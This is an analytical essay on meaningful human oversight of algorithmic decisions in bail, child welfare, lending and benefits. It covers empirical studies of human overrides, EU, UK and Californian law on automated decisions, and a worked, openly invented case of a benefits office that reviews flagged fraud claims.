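*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measures whether judges' overrides improve outcomes in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. It compares each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants, so the two can differ only in whom they release. If a judge releases 80%, the algorithm releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The algorithm would release some people whom the judge detained. Because the court assigned defendants to judges more or less at random, the paper could use other judges' cases to estimate how those people would have behaved if released.

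On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. Angelova and colleagues later published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* with the same main finding.

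The good and bad judges had the same powers and used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way, but they differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the good judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and the bad judges to demographic factors such as race. The bad judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been released before trial and then arrested for a serious violent crime, even though that crime was largely irrelevant to the later defendants. So two judges can have the same agency by Wagner's criteria while only one helps the court to track the facts.

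Green's 2022 review of 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that none of these approaches works reliably, because most of the evidence suggests people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London, for example, thought matches from a facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were.

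Green argues that oversight policies can do harm by making a bad algorithm look safe and shifting the blame onto the people who operate it. He thinks officials who trust an algorithm so little that they want frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it. This conflicts with Wagner's demand that operators regularly use their authority, but Green is right that frequent overrides are a poor substitute for an accurate algorithm.

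Green's general conclusion is probably too strong. In Dane County, following the PSA in every case would have been worse than letting the judge depart from it. Many experiments on automation bias also use people who have little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Some other studies of experts doing familiar work did find it, but the evidence was much weaker. The sample of studies is small, and experts differ from online workers in many ways, so the survey doesn't show exactly what protected the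 experts.

Working conditions also affect whether people correct a system's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions from an AI when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. An employer can fairly easily make errors less work to correct. Changing people's attitudes to AI is harder, and making them more suspicious could lead them to reject good suggestions too.

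### Call workers who saw through a faulty score

The best evidence that operators can catch a machine's errors comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the workers who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, these workers saw a risk score between 1 and 20 for most cases. The score was based on predictions of how likely the child was to end up in care and how likely somebody was to call about the child again. If the score for ending up in care was 18 or more, the worker needed a supervisor's approval *not* to investigate.

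Somebody later discovered that the program had been miscalculating some of its inputs, often by recording a zero where a family had a history with public services. Many scores were only slightly wrong, but some were far too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues could recalculate the correct scores and compare them with what workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports, including some from the months before the county adopted the tool, and left out cases that the law required the county to investigate.

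The workers hadn't ignored the tool. Before its introduction, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have had the highest-risk label if the program had been running correctly. Afterwards they investigated 71%. But they didn't follow it blindly either:

- Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose score was too low, and only about 30% of the rest.
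- Among cases that should have had the highest-risk label, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the score for ending up in care was more than 12 points too low.
- They investigated 66% of all cases that displayed the highest-risk label, but only 57% of those that displayed it by mistake.

The workers were therefore better at noticing when a score was too low than when it was too high. They still investigated more than half of the families the program had wrongly labelled, compared with about 45% of all families. Except at the top of the scale, scores that were too high made little difference to how closely the workers followed the tool.

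De-Arteaga and colleagues think several working conditions helped. The workers heard the call itself and could open the county's records, where the family's history was correct even when the program had counted it as zero. They had time to look, and they had learned the job before the score existed. They needed a supervisor's approval to reject the highest-risk label, but they still rejected it in about a third of cases.

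This was not an experiment, so nobody can be sure which of these conditions mattered. But the setting was real, and an experiment that deliberately gave workers false scores about children in danger would be unethical.

### Whether the workers restored tracking

The fault accidentally created the conditions of a test for tracking, in which an assessor changes the score while the family's circumstances stay the same. The rate of investigation hardly changed for the children who should have had the highest-risk label. The program failed to track the facts in these cases, but the program and workers together responded to them because the workers had another way of finding out about the family.

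The workers' agency restored tracking for those children, at least to the extent that the correct score reflected the facts that mattered. It was much less effective at restoring tracking for families whose scores were too high, and some of them went through an investigation they might otherwise have avoided.

The correct score is also an imperfect standard, since it predicts events such as a child's removal from home rather than the abuse itself. The workers' judgement has some independent support. Among the cases they investigated with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers who visited the families offered services to more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with only 15% of the rest. However, the visiting social workers may have relied on some of the same records, so this check isn't completely independent.

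The repair may also have been fragile. Workers who learned the job with the score on their screens might read the records less carefully, and then the same fault could do much more damage. Correcting individual cases also left the fault in the program. As with the programmers and commanders, a worker might understand her own responsibility without knowing how the software went wrong. Control of the whole system also required someone to find the fault, understand it and take responsibility for fixing it.

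### Which failures more agency can repair

More agency helps most when the machine gets a checkable fact wrong and the operator has an independent source for it. Allegheny's workers could read a family's history, and a clerk with the original payslips can see that the program has used somebody else's income. Operators have a much harder time judging whether a particular defendant will miss court next month, because nobody can look that up. Angelova and colleagues' results suggest that most of the judges they studied made such predictions worse, although a few had useful knowledge that the algorithm lacked.

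Even when clerks can check for an error, the organisation should use their overrides to find its cause. If clerks reverse 30 refusals because the program confused names, somebody should fix the name-matching instead of relying on clerks to catch later errors.

When a score measures the wrong thing, it is usually better to change what it predicts or stop using it, as Green recommends. Giving operators more time to study the score won't help, but they can sometimes compensate if it omits something they can find out in the individual case, such as whether a defendant needs transport. An employer who relies on this should have evidence that operators ask about such things and use the answers well.

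Operators also can't correct errors in cases they never see. The bank has to change the program's rule for choosing cases, or regularly send clerks a random sample of the cases it leaves out. Clerks who could search the refused applications would have more agency, but they would still need a reason to search them.

Controlling a pattern across many decisions requires someone who can see the totals and has the power to act on them. In Kentucky, that person could compare judges' release rates for defendants with the same score and ask the outliers for reasons. If the reasons were poor, the legislature could make its recommendation harder to override. This would make the judges more consistent but reduce their agency, and it would do harm if the recommendation were worse than the judges' own decisions. Dane County's results are a good reason to run a local trial before restricting judges.

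Restrictions could also depend on skill. Angelova and colleagues ask how to constrain the least skilled decision-makers when training doesn't help. If a court let only the best tenth of its judges override the algorithm, its decisions might track the risk of misconduct better than they do now, but the other nine-tenths of its judges would have less agency.

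## Which standard the law applies

A legislature that makes a recommendation harder to override reduces its judges' agency. Many laws on automated decisions have the opposite aim and give organisations a reason to involve a person who can really decide the case. Most of these laws are closer to Wagner's standard than to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's, although some EU rules also place demands on the system:

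| Rule | Main question | Closer to | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Did software alone make a decision that seriously affects somebody? | Agency | In force, with changes proposed |
| The EU's directive on passenger name records | Did a person review the match, and can people understand what produced it? | Agency, with limits on the software | In force |
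| The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Did a person have a meaningful part in the decision? | Agency | In force |
| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | Did a person with enough knowledge and authority analyse the output? | Agency | In force, but businesses have until January 2027 to comply |
| Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act | Can people oversee the system, and has its user chosen suitable people to do so? | Both, in part | Duties start in December 2027 or later |

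Britain's Automated Vehicles Act is closer to a control test because the government judges how the vehicle drives. However, the Act doesn't cover decisions such as loans.

### What Article 22 requires of the human

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan would normally count. Software may still decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022, *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*). If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

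The loan applicant should therefore either have a person involved before the decision or be able to ask for one afterwards.

Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018 address Wagner's loophole, in which a clerk only rubber-stamps decisions. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), restates their position that a company can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement" and that a token gesture isn't enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

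This is very close to an agency test, because the guidelines apply three of Wagner's criteria (authority, competence and information) to the person who handles the case. The clerk whose screen has only a "confirm" button would fail the test, even though the head of lending understands the program perfectly and the bank's decisions track the facts. Good control of the system doesn't exempt the bank from Article 22, so the bank would need one of the three exceptions.

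The legal test is stricter than Wagner's in that it requires people to use their agency as well as have it. The clerk who tosses a coin has agency, but he doesn't consider the relevant data, so his involvement probably isn't meaningful under the guidelines.

### What decided the main court cases

In 2022 Lazcoz and de Hert called Article 22 an unenforceable second-class right, like the 1995 rule it replaced. Courts have since made it much stronger.

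On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber's software had flagged the drivers, and Uber said that its employees had then investigated and made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court held that Uber had not shown the human involvement to be much more than a symbolic act. Uber hadn't shown what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and there was no evidence that anyone had talked to the drivers in person.

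Uber lost because it couldn't prove that its employees had a real part in the decisions, not because the court found them powerless. A bank in the same position would therefore need good evidence of what its clerks know and do, and a written procedure that mentions a human reviewer would not be enough.

The EU Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 later that year, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) places the case among several recent rulings that have made the law on automated decisions more precise. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms. It argued that the lender had made the decision and that SCHUFA had only supplied a number.

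The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. The Court of Justice also wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the lender's step counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the lender usually couldn't.

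The SCHUFA ruling applies more broadly than the Uber ruling, since it could cover a decision even if a clerk at the lender had plenty of time and full authority. The Court looked at how strongly the outcome depended on the score. This is a sensible way to find out where the decision is made, but it has the same weakness as counting overrides. A careful lender will nearly always follow a score that is nearly always right, and the Court didn't say how a lender could show that it had considered each case and agreed with the score.

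In June 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on passenger name records, the airline booking data in Wagner's border example. The EU's directive on these records allows software to compare passengers with databases and with criteria set in advance, but a person must review each match before the authorities act on it. The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019, human review found that at least five out of six matches were wrong. If the software flags 600 people at that error rate, a reviewer who confirms every match would wrongly send about 500 of them for further checks.

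The Court required clear criteria for the review and told authorities to prefer the review's result to the software's. It also prohibited self-learning systems that can change their own assessment criteria without human involvement. If people can't find out why the software flagged a passenger, the reviewer can't check the match properly and the passenger can't effectively challenge it in court.

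This prohibition applies to the machine, so the ruling comes closer to meaningful human control than the other two. It leaves people in control of the criteria, which makes it easier for someone to understand and answer for them. But fixed criteria can still be bad. A system that flags everybody who pays in cash would fail to track the facts even if its rules never changed.

### The Dutch authority's guide to human intervention

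The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens published its final guide on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The guide groups its advice under people, technology and design, process, and governance. Much of it develops Wagner's criteria. The draft quotes his findings on content moderators at length and states that a decision becomes more automated the more a person has to adapt to the algorithm.

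The draft gives several examples of people who spot an error but can't act on it. In one, monitoring software emails a manager that an employee is underperforming. The manager immediately sees that the software has picked the wrong employee, and he may have the formal authority to correct the error, but nobody has told him how to change anything in the system.

Beyond Wagner's list, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens points out that the first thing people see tends to influence their later judgement, so a label such as "potential fraudster" may prejudice a reviewer before they open the file. It suggests adding randomly chosen people to those the algorithm selects, so that reviewers can't assume everyone in front of them is suspicious. If a decision needs both medical and technical knowledge, a team may have to make it.

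The draft recommends testing with seeded cases, which it calls "mystery shopping". It treats the number of overrides only as a starting point for investigation. It also warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm. The draft cites an Austrian court's ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its staff so that they don't adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

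The draft guide sets no minimum time for a decision because the time needed depends on the context, and it warns that meaningful human intervention can't make an unethical decision acceptable. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) says the final guide also does not settle when an outcome counts as a "decision" or when it affects somebody "significantly". A company may need to answer both questions before it knows whether Article 22 applies.

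The authority's approach to the Dutch tax office shows how an agency test can work alongside requirements for the system. In formal advice, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that public bodies may use software to select people for closer checks without a specific law, provided they first investigate and address the risk of discrimination and then reassess it regularly. In a letter to the tax office, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) added that selection must not have significant consequences for a person until there has been meaningful human intervention.

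The tax office, the Belastingdienst, summarised the authority's three concerns in its reply. The office might not be able to show that its selection criteria were objective and lawful, it had no regular checks for discrimination, and it did not always have meaningful human intervention after selection, or could not yet prove that it did. Giving inspectors more time could help with the last problem but would do little about biased criteria.

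### The British and Californian tests

The UK kept its own version of Article 22 when it left the EU. According to *Rethinking creative fairness under the UK’s new automated decision-making rules*, that version amounted to a near-total ban on significant decisions made by software alone, and section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with looser rules. The new rules took effect in early 2026. Companies may now automate most significant decisions if they tell people about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rules for sensitive data, such as health records, remain stricter.

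Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no *meaningful human involvement* in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. According to the legal publisher Chambers and Partners, an employer must ensure that a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. Having a manager who only hears complaints afterwards would not be enough.

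This is again an agency test, but the Act itself has little detail on competence, time or information. It lets ministers specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, consulted on draft guidance until 29 May 2026, according to the newsletter Keystone Insights.

California's definition is more precise. The state's privacy agency regulates technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Human involvement counts only if the person:

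- knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

These conditions match qualification, access to information and authority on Wagner's list. As in the EU guidelines, the person must actually do the analysis, so the coin-tossing clerk fails here too. The rules took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. They will have to give people notice, explain on request how the technology reached a decision, and in many cases let people opt out. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

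### Proposed changes to Article 22

The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new version would set out when companies may make solely automated decisions, instead of beginning with a person's right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

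EU governments have resisted part of this. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the campaign group EDRi welcomed an early compromise among them because it seemed to drop the change to Article 22's structure. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), appears to restore the right but keep the more permissive reading of "necessary" in its explanatory text.

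Governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations with the European Parliament can begin only once its members have agreed their own position. The original Article 22 therefore still applied in November 2026.

If automation counts as "necessary" only when no person could do the job, hardly any bank lending program will qualify, because people assessed loans before programs existed. Under the proposed reading, a bank could automate its decisions openly. No clerk would be involved before the decision, but the applicant would be entitled to ask for a person afterwards. This would be worse than having a careful clerk from the start, but possibly better than having a clerk who confirms every automated decision.

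### How the AI Act combines demands on the system and the overseer

Under the GDPR, the test is whether a person really took part in the decision. The AI Act requires human oversight of certain high-risk systems whether or not a person takes part in each decision. These include programs that assess people's creditworthiness, so the bank can't avoid the Act's duties by having a clerk sign each decision. The EDPS also notes that data protection law and the AI Act provide for human intervention in different contexts.

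Article 14 mainly concerns the companies that build these systems. They must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As appropriate to the system, overseers must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when something goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
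- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop it safely.

If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must normally confirm each match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These organisations must also monitor how the system works and keep its logs for at least six months.

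Together, the two articles cover most of Wagner's criteria. Article 14 requires usable information and controls, which make agency possible, and Article 26 requires the organisation to find someone who can use them. Neither sets a minimum time per case, so a bank could buy a well-designed program, train its clerk thoroughly and still give him ten seconds per application, although he would then arguably lack the necessary support.

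Other parts of the Act come closer to meaningful human control. Suppliers must manage risks, use suitable data and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, which should help a system track the relevant facts, although an accurate program may still measure the wrong thing, as cash bail shows. Suppliers must also give users instructions that describe the system's foreseeable risks. This could help with tracing, because a supplier that knows its program confuses people who share a name would have to tell the bank. But the Act doesn't require any one person to understand both the system and their own responsibility for it.

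Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026. The EU adopted a postponement on 29 June, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Until December 2027, a loan applicant whom the bank rejects has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

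### Why the law can encourage a nominal human

If a person has a meaningful part in the decision, Article 22 doesn't apply. The bank then doesn't need one of the exceptions, and it doesn't have to offer human intervention or a chance to contest the decision under that article. The GDPR's special duty to explain the logic of automated decisions doesn't apply either. Similarly, the California rules don't cover technology if a qualified person does the required analysis.

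This makes sense when the person really decides, but it also gives organisations a reason to add somebody who only appears to decide. Suppose the bank handles 100,000 applications a year. It needs about 60 full-time clerks if they spend an hour on each application, but at ten seconds each, one clerk can do the year's work in about seven weeks. Either way, the applicant could get the same letter saying that a member of staff decided her case.

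The applicant may then be worse off than if the bank had openly used software alone. A nominal clerk makes no legal difference, so the applicant should have the same rights as anyone else subject to an automated decision, but the bank will treat the decision as human and won't offer them. She may also never discover the problem, because, as Lazcoz and de Hert note, people have no individual right to find out about the human in the loop. The drivers had to take Uber to court to find out about theirs.

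Stricter tests of meaningful human involvement help only if somebody checks that organisations meet them. The Amsterdam court made checking easier by expecting Uber to prove what its reviewers did. The SCHUFA ruling also weakens the incentive to add a nominal reviewer, because a clerk at the bank no longer exempts the company that calculates the score from the rules on automated decisions if the bank relies heavily on that score. Regulators could go further by requiring organisations to publish how long reviewers spend on cases and how many deliberately planted errors they catch, which would be more useful than override rates.

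A better solution for serious decisions may be to keep the most important safeguards whether or not a person took part. The AI Act partly does this by requiring oversight of every high-risk system. If the applicant could always get an explanation and contest a refusal, the bank would save much less by pretending that a clerk had decided. But a bank whose clerks consider every case carefully would have to pay for these safeguards too.

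### The affected person's right to contest

The right to contest a decision gives the applicant some influence of her own over it. A clerk with full authority may decide her case well without hearing from her, but he may not know that the program has counted somebody else's debts as hers, an error she can point out immediately.

To do so, she needs to know why the bank refused her. The Dutch authority's draft guidance on explanations, which Hogan Lovells summarises, describes explanation as a way for people to check the data, seek human intervention and challenge the decision. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian case in which a mobile phone company had used an automated credit check and refused somebody a €10-a-month contract. The Court held that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. Explaining how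 different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but providing a complicated formula would not.

That kind of explanation resembles a small test of tracking. If the bank tells the applicant that she would have got the loan had her income been €200 higher, she can compare the figure with her payslips. If it says that a different postcode would have changed the decision, she has found a possible fault in the program and grounds for a complaint.

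Contesting a decision achieves little if the reviewer only runs the same program again. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers its advice on human intervention relevant to reviews after the decision too. The reviewer needs the time, information and authority that the first clerk may have lacked, and should preferably be someone else.

Individual challenges also can't replace control of the system. Suppose the bank wrongly refuses 1,000 people a year, 5% of them contest the decision, and reviewers correct 80% of those errors. Only 40 of the 1,000 get their loans. Those who complain may also be the ones with the most time and education. But even 40 successful challenges can reveal a pattern, and the Dutch authority recommends treating complaints and objections as a sign that an organisation needs to re-examine its process.

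### Whether the right to a human decision has failed

In *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), Oxford law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl argues that the law should stop relying on that right. He considers the aims people give for it, from making decisions more accurate to protecting individual dignity, and concludes that it has achieved none of them. He wants the law to foster human agency by other means, with people involved before, after and above the loop.

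In an interview for Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss*, he says that a human in the loop may be a good start but often won't work and doesn't necessarily protect people from bias or error. He wants the law to give people real opportunities to influence and contest decisions, and to hold somebody accountable for them. In the workplace, this could mean that employers involve employees before buying a program and give them an effective appeal after it has made a decision.

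His "agency" is therefore broader than Wagner's. It includes workers subject to a decision and people who shape the system long before any case arises, much as the military writers' version includes designers and testers. Somebody could accept his argument and still use Wagner's criteria to check whether the person hearing an appeal has real power.

The case against the right is strongest when the right is meant to improve accuracy. Green's review and most of the bail studies give little reason to expect that adding a person will correct a program's errors. The legal scholar Aziz Huq reached a similar conclusion after examining the possible justifications. As The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) explains, he proposed a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. An applicant with that right could complain about a careless clerk as well as a faulty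 program. But she might find it very hard to prove that a better decision was available, while she can at least ask whether a person considered her case.

Dignity is a separate reason for human involvement, one that doesn't depend on people being more accurate. In *AI in the Courtroom*, Lefley argues that human dignity includes protection from dehumanisation, and uses this to interpret the right to a fair trial when AI might replace a judge. A defendant may reasonably want somebody who can understand what prison would mean to her, even if a program would choose the same sentence. A nominal judge would not satisfy this wish, so dignity supports making human involvement real more than it supports abandoning it.

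Lazcoz and de Hert defend human intervention mainly because it makes organisations accountable. They agree that it doesn't solve every problem and that an individual right alone achieves little. But if a company must show that a person with real power took part, and must assess this before and during the system's use, regulators have something specific to inspect. The Uber case fits this argument because it was decided on Uber's lack of evidence.

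The verdict that Article 22 has "failed on all counts" is probably too harsh. Drivers, borrowers and phone customers have used it to challenge decisions that companies would not explain. Adams-Prassl is right that these victories were slow and helped few people, and that Article 22 does nothing to improve a system before it causes harm. But his alternatives would take time to create, and abolishing the right first would leave a gap in protection until then. Britain relaxed its general restriction on automated decisions but kept the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision, so its experience may eventually provide some evidence of how useful the restriction itself was.

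The law can also use both approaches. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers people who work through apps such as Uber's, adopted several ideas from a proposal by Adams-Prassl and his colleagues. A human must make any decision to suspend or terminate a worker's account. Companies must evaluate the effects of their automated systems with workers' representatives at least every two years. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review of important decisions. Overseers need competence, training and the authority to override the systems, and companies may not dismiss or discipline them for using that authority. EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law.

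## Choosing the standard and assessing a system: a worked case

The EU's Platform Work Directive requires a human to decide whether to suspend a worker's account, but a law can require a human decision-maker without specifying what that person should achieve. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, argues that people who call for meaningful human control mostly discuss who should have it and when, without asking why. An organisation that knows why it wants a person involved can work out where in the process to involve them and which standard to apply.

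### What the human is there for

Davidovic, a philosopher, identifies five purposes. The last column of this table isn't hers, but follows from what each standard tests:

| Purpose | Where the person belongs | Standard that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and precision | Wherever tests show the fewest errors | Either, depending on the tests |
| Responsibility and accountability | Several places are possible, if the assignment is clear | Control, because of tracing |
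| Morality and dignity | At the last step before the decision takes effect | Agency |
| Democratic engagement and consent | Among the affected people | Neither by itself; whoever hears a challenge needs agency |
| Institutional stability | Wherever the person increases public trust | Neither, if appearance is enough |

If the purpose is safety, Davidovic thinks where to involve a person is purely an empirical question. A person should check each decision if that reduces errors. If it doesn't, the person may do more good by deciding where the program is allowed to run. People are more likely to help when the context is hard to model or the surroundings may change unexpectedly.

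Davidovic separates responsibility from accountability, which sometimes requires only that somebody can find out why the decision was A rather than B. Software that explains a program's outputs may be enough for that. Responsibility needs a human, since nobody can meaningfully hold a machine responsible. She allows even an arbitrary choice of person, as long as it is clear who is responsible. That could work for deciding who pays compensation, but it is a bad way to assign blame, because the person may know nothing about the system. She partly guards against this by adding that a responsible person probably needs enough explanation to form a justified belief.

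Dignity usually requires a human at the end of the process, no matter how accurate the program is. Davidovic mentions that people might want a human there when medical resources and social services are distributed. With democratic engagement, the affected people exercise some control. A prisoner seeking parole, for instance, would need to understand a risk score well enough to challenge it.

The last purpose is the most dubious. A backup driver might make pedestrians trust a self-driving car without making it any safer, and Davidovic leaves open whether that is a good reason to have one. For a public body it seems a poor reason, because people who discover that a reviewer is only for show will have good grounds to trust the body less. Reassurance may also have little effect. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research on benefit recipients' views of AI, in which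 measures such as a hypothetical right of appeal increased their trust only slightly.

The purpose of human control also determines what the person has to know. Davidovic points out that someone overseeing a program for safety may need to know only when not to trust it. Someone deciding whether to use the program in a new place may need to know what data the developers trained it on. So it is often a mistake to give up on human control just because nobody can fully explain a program.

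### When each standard fits

Agency is the right standard when a case needs judgement, there is time for it, and the operator can learn something that the machine can't. Suppose a benefits office has to decide whether two people who share a flat are living as a couple. An official can ring them, ask how they split the rent, and hear an explanation that the claim form has no box for.

If any of these conditions is missing, the case for insisting on an operator's decision is much weaker. Comparing a payslip with an income limit takes no judgement. An official with five seconds to decide can't ring anyone. If she has only the data the program used, the bail studies suggest that she may well make the decisions worse. Dignity can still be a reason to give her the decision, but then she needs the time to make it properly.

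Control is the right standard when the action is fast, continuous or spread over many parties. An insulin pump that adjusts the dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, some while the patient is asleep. Nobody could approve each one, but a doctor can set limits, and an assessor can test whether the dose follows the patient's blood sugar. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that people are expected to supervise systems whose pace and scale are far beyond what humans can handle. An assessor who tested only the operator of such a system would only confirm that the task is impossible.

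A system whose work is spread over many parties needs a test of control for a different reason. If one company writes the program, a tax authority supplies the data and a benefits office sets the policy, the official who handles a claim may decide it well but be unable to find a fault that began with one of the other parties.

An organisation needs both standards when an official decides cases that a machine has selected. Agency protects the people whose cases the official sees, while control also covers how the machine selected those cases and what happens to everyone else.

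When a decision needs judgement but leaves no time for it, neither test will make the arrangement satisfactory. The organisation should try to make time. For example, a benefits office could pay an urgent claim today and examine it next week, as long as it can recover the money without causing hardship. If that isn't possible, it may be better not to automate the decision.

### A benefits office whose reviewers examine flagged claims

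The benefits office in this example and its figures are invented. The office receives 60,000 claims a year. A program from an outside supplier scores every claim for fraud risk and flags the 3,000 with the highest scores. Reviewers decide whether to pay the flagged claims. The office pays the other 57,000 without anyone reading them.

Real public bodies have used similar systems. According to the Max Planck Society, Amsterdam piloted Smart Check, which used data such as addresses, family composition, income and earlier claims to select welfare applications for investigation. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to find possible fraud in requests for advances, payments people can get before their first regular benefit payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, says that an employee decides every request the model refers.

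The hypothetical office wants reviewers to help it stop fraud without refusing honest people. It also thinks nobody should lose a benefit unless a person has considered the case. Since officials decide cases that a machine selects, the assessor applies both standards.

**Agency.** The office's five reviewers each have 1,500 hours a year for this work, or 7,500 hours in total, which allows 2.5 hours per flagged claim. When experienced staff decide a sample of claims without the program, they need about an hour for the easy ones and up to six for the hardest, with an average just under 2.5. The reviewers can spend less time on easy claims and more on hard ones, so they have enough time.

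The reviewers also see the complete file, can phone the claimant, and may pay or refuse a claim without a manager's approval. They pay 2,400 of the 3,000 flagged claims, so they don't treat a flag as proof of fraud. The assessor mixes 50 fictional claims into their work, and they decide 45 correctly. The office disciplines reviewers for carelessness but not for honest mistakes. They therefore have meaningful agency over the claims they review.

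Nobody has agency over the other 57,000 claims. The office would need 100 reviewers instead of five to spend 2.5 hours on each of the 60,000 claims, a total of 150,000 hours.

**Tracking.** The assessor writes down the office's reasons and the facts that bear on them. False payslips and undeclared income are relevant to fraud. The office's policy is that moving house often is no reason to suspect anybody. To see whether the facts support this policy, the assessor looks at how the supplier trained the program. The program learned from old investigations, in which inspectors visited frequent movers much more than other people and so caught more of them. In a random sample of claims, frequent movers are no more likely to commit fraud than anyone else.

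The assessor then pairs each of 200 claims with a copy that differs only in the number of past addresses. Half of the original claims are flagged and half are not, because a random sample of 200 would include only about ten flagged claims. Changing the number of addresses changes the result in 70 pairs (35%). Fifty flagged claims lose their flag when the number falls from five to one, and 20 unflagged claims become flagged when it rises from one to five. Because the sample contains so many flagged claims, 35% is not an estimate for all 60,000 claims. It is still far above the limit of 2%, or four pairs, that the assessor set before the test.

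The reviewers partly correct this fault. If the program flags an honest claimant because she has moved five times, a reviewer will probably approve her claim, though only after she has waited and perhaps sent more documents. But reviewers can't catch fraud in claims they never see. Suppose two people submit the same false payslip. A reviewer catches the one who was flagged for having five past addresses, but the office pays the other, who wasn't flagged because he has always lived in one place. The final decisions therefore also depend on the number of addresses, so the arrangement as a whole fails tracking.

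The program's overall results look much better than this. Reviewers find fraud in 600 of the 3,000 flagged claims, or 20%. When the assessor has them examine 500 unflagged claims chosen at random, they find fraud in five, or 1%. That suggests about 570 fraudulent claims among the 57,000 unflagged claims, although with such a small sample the true number could be from about 190 to 1,300. A flagged claim is about ten times as likely to be fraudulent as one picked at random from all 60,000. DWP reports that its real model is about three times as effective as random selection. Such a comparison shows that a program is useful for finding fraud, but not that it responds to the right facts.

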